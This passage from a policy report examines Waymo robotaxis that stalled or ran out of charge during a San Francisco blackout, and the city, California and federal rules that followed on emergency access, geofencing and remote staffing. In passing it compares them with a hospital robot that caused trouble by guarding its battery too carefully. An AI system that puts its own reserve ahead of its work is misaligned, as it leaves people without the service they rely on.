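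Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. These would explain why the cars were stuck, but whether they ran flat also depended on how much charge they had in reserve. These cars caused problems for other people by running out of charge, unlike the hospital robot, which did so by protecting its battery too carefully. A reserve that gets a car back to its depot on a normal evening may not last through a two-hour jam, and cars with similar reserves may run flat on the same road at about the same time. Larger reserves would reduce the risk but leave less charge for paid trips.

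### The company and the city

Waymo told the commission that the current rulemaking did not need to address any safety or reliability issues raised by the blackout, because the company had already identified improvements. It also opposed any required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs will change as the cars become able to handle more situations without help. These arguments are partly persuasive, since Waymo announced its first software changes within days and a fixed staffing level could soon be out of date.

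But on the night of the blackout, Waymo followed a protocol that put its passengers first, and the people stuck behind its stopped cars had no say in it. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, told the city that Waymo had not paused the service immediately because the protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely.

A committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, conceded that "the city cannot regulate Waymo". During the blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads, and the company complied. Lurie had influence but no authority to order this, and it depended on a mayor having time to call. At the hearing, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to build the city's "avoid the area" notices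 into its software. Cooper said he couldn't commit to that.

In July, Supervisor Connie Chan proposed that the city charge a "cost recovery fee" when a driverless car causes a false emergency report or impedes a response. ABC7's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) calls this a fine, but the difference may matter because a city that can't regulate how the cars drive might still be able to recover the costs they impose on it. The city attorney was still drafting the measure at the time.

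The fire department had 31 internal incident reports by then. A spokesman described fire engines coming nose to nose with Waymos that had detected the siren and stopped. Drivers should usually stop when they hear a siren, but on a narrow street a stopped car can block the engine.

### The state's rules

California holds most of the formal authority. The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying the cars. The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, partly to implement the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026), the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

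The DMV describes the main changes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can issue a geofencing directive, an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars.
- Police can cite a company for moving violations by its cars.

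After receiving a geofencing directive, a company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If its cars violate the restriction, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

If these rules had applied in December, a 53-minute wait on the hotline would have been a clear breach. A geofencing order might have helped less. The company would have had to direct its cars to leave, but a car at a dark junction might still have needed confirmation before it could move. An order covering a third of the city could also have sent hundreds of cars towards the same exits. The power is better suited to a street or a few blocks around a fire. The fire chief knows which roads the engines need there, and on Raz's test that kind of knowledge supports the chief's authority. The company can then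 work out how to move its cars.

The rules had been in force for three days when the cars ran out of charge near the Presidio, and without charge they could not have followed an order to leave.

### The federal letter and the federal bill

On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The problem extended beyond San Francisco. The day before the city's hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

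NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the failure a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). By that description, a blocked ambulance is a vehicle fault within the agency's field, and not just a local traffic problem. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that Morrison named no company. He asked developers for solutions and warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers, but his letter did not set a standard that a car could be checked against.

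Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in Congress on 3 August. The bill would require standard emergency guides and a 24-hour hotline, and would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how autonomous vehicles must support first responders. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), published in November, describes the bill as unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though a later transport law could include it.

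### Senate Bill 1246

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements apply from 1 July 2028. When a robotaxi obstructs traffic or emergency access, the company will have to dispatch a local technician who can move or tow it. In a fleetwide failure, the company must also tell local authorities where its cars are and what condition they are in. Conklin (2026) argues for the bill in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written on behalf of Cal Cities, an association of the state's cities, and notes that companies previously had no duty to help at the scene.

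Lawmakers considered going much further into how companies run their fleets. The table compares the signed law, as Legal 500 summarises it, with two stages of the draft, taken from an analysis for the California Legislature:

| | Early draft | Amended draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local technicians | At the scene within 10 minutes | At the scene within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | Dispatched immediately |
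| Remote staff | One for every three cars | One for every five cars | Enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions |

With one remote worker for every five cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 remote staff, compared with Waymo's 70. The signed wording may require much less. If the "maximum number" means the number of requests that could arrive in a blackout, companies will need either a large reserve of staff or far fewer requests. If it means the number of sessions a company plans to run, the rule would have made little difference in December.

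The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States. At the hearing, Mahmood had objected to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. The requirement may not cover those assistants, because they advise the cars but don't drive them.

City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue when a car blocks first responders in an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The penalty is up to $10,000 per vehicle, paid to the local government. Even if all three cars that hindered crews in December had exceeded the limit, the city could have collected at most $30,000. A company would pay nothing under this provision for blocking an ambulance for 29 minutes, although a patient could die in far less time. Companies may worry more about their permits, or about the quarterly statistics the DMV will have to publish on each company.

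### Uniform rules or local control

Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the DMV's regulations as "a clear, workable path". The industry's case for state rules is partly practical, because a single robotaxi trip can pass through several cities. If each city had its own hotline, map format and stopping rules, the software would have to switch between them at every boundary, which would create new ways for a car to get stuck.

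Critics of SB 1246 think even a statewide rule can be too detailed. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised the April version for "rigid, prescriptive rules" and preferred standards based on performance. Such a standard might set a time limit for clearing a street and let the company choose between hiring staff and improving its software. Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco, so rules that slowed its growth might lead to more deaths. This argument is strong if the figure is right, but crash statistics don't count harm to patients from delayed ambulances.

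The city argues that its crews and residents have to deal with the problems the cars cause. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its emergency management department, complained that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. The city also has to plan for earthquakes, and the engineer Philip Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with one. LexisNexis (2025) reports that he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want fleets above a certain size to need additional permits. Residents can also vote out supervisors whose handling of the cars they dislike, but they have no such power over Waymo's managers.

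Full local control would also carry a risk, because a city with the power to set emergency rules could use them to keep robotaxis out for reasons unrelated to emergencies. Much of the public comment at the March hearing came from union members worried about drivers' jobs, which is a legitimate political question but a separate one.

SB 1246 gives each side part of what it wanted, since the state writes one set of duties and local lawyers can enforce some of them in court. Geofencing is similar, in that local officials apply a state rule. Neither measure lets a city choose how many robotaxis may operate on an ordinary day.

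### What the rules leave to the company

Nearly all these measures limit the fleet's effects on other people. They cover how quickly the company must answer its hotline, how soon the cars must receive an order to leave a street, and how long a car may block a fire engine. Like the 15% floor on the hospital robot's battery, they are constraints within which the company chooses its own goals. Waymo still decides how certain a car must be before it crosses a dark junction, and whether to finish its passengers' trips when the city wants the streets clear.

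This division has practical advantages. An official can measure how long a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, but would struggle to check how its software weighs a passenger's delay against a small risk of a crash. The company also knows its software better than legislators do, and can change it faster than they can amend a law.

The weakness of such limits is that they mostly deal with failures that have already begun. None of the provisions described here sets a minimum battery level for a car heading into heavy traffic. From July 2028, Waymo will have to send a technician to a robotaxi that runs out of battery and blocks the road, but the company will still decide when its cars charge.
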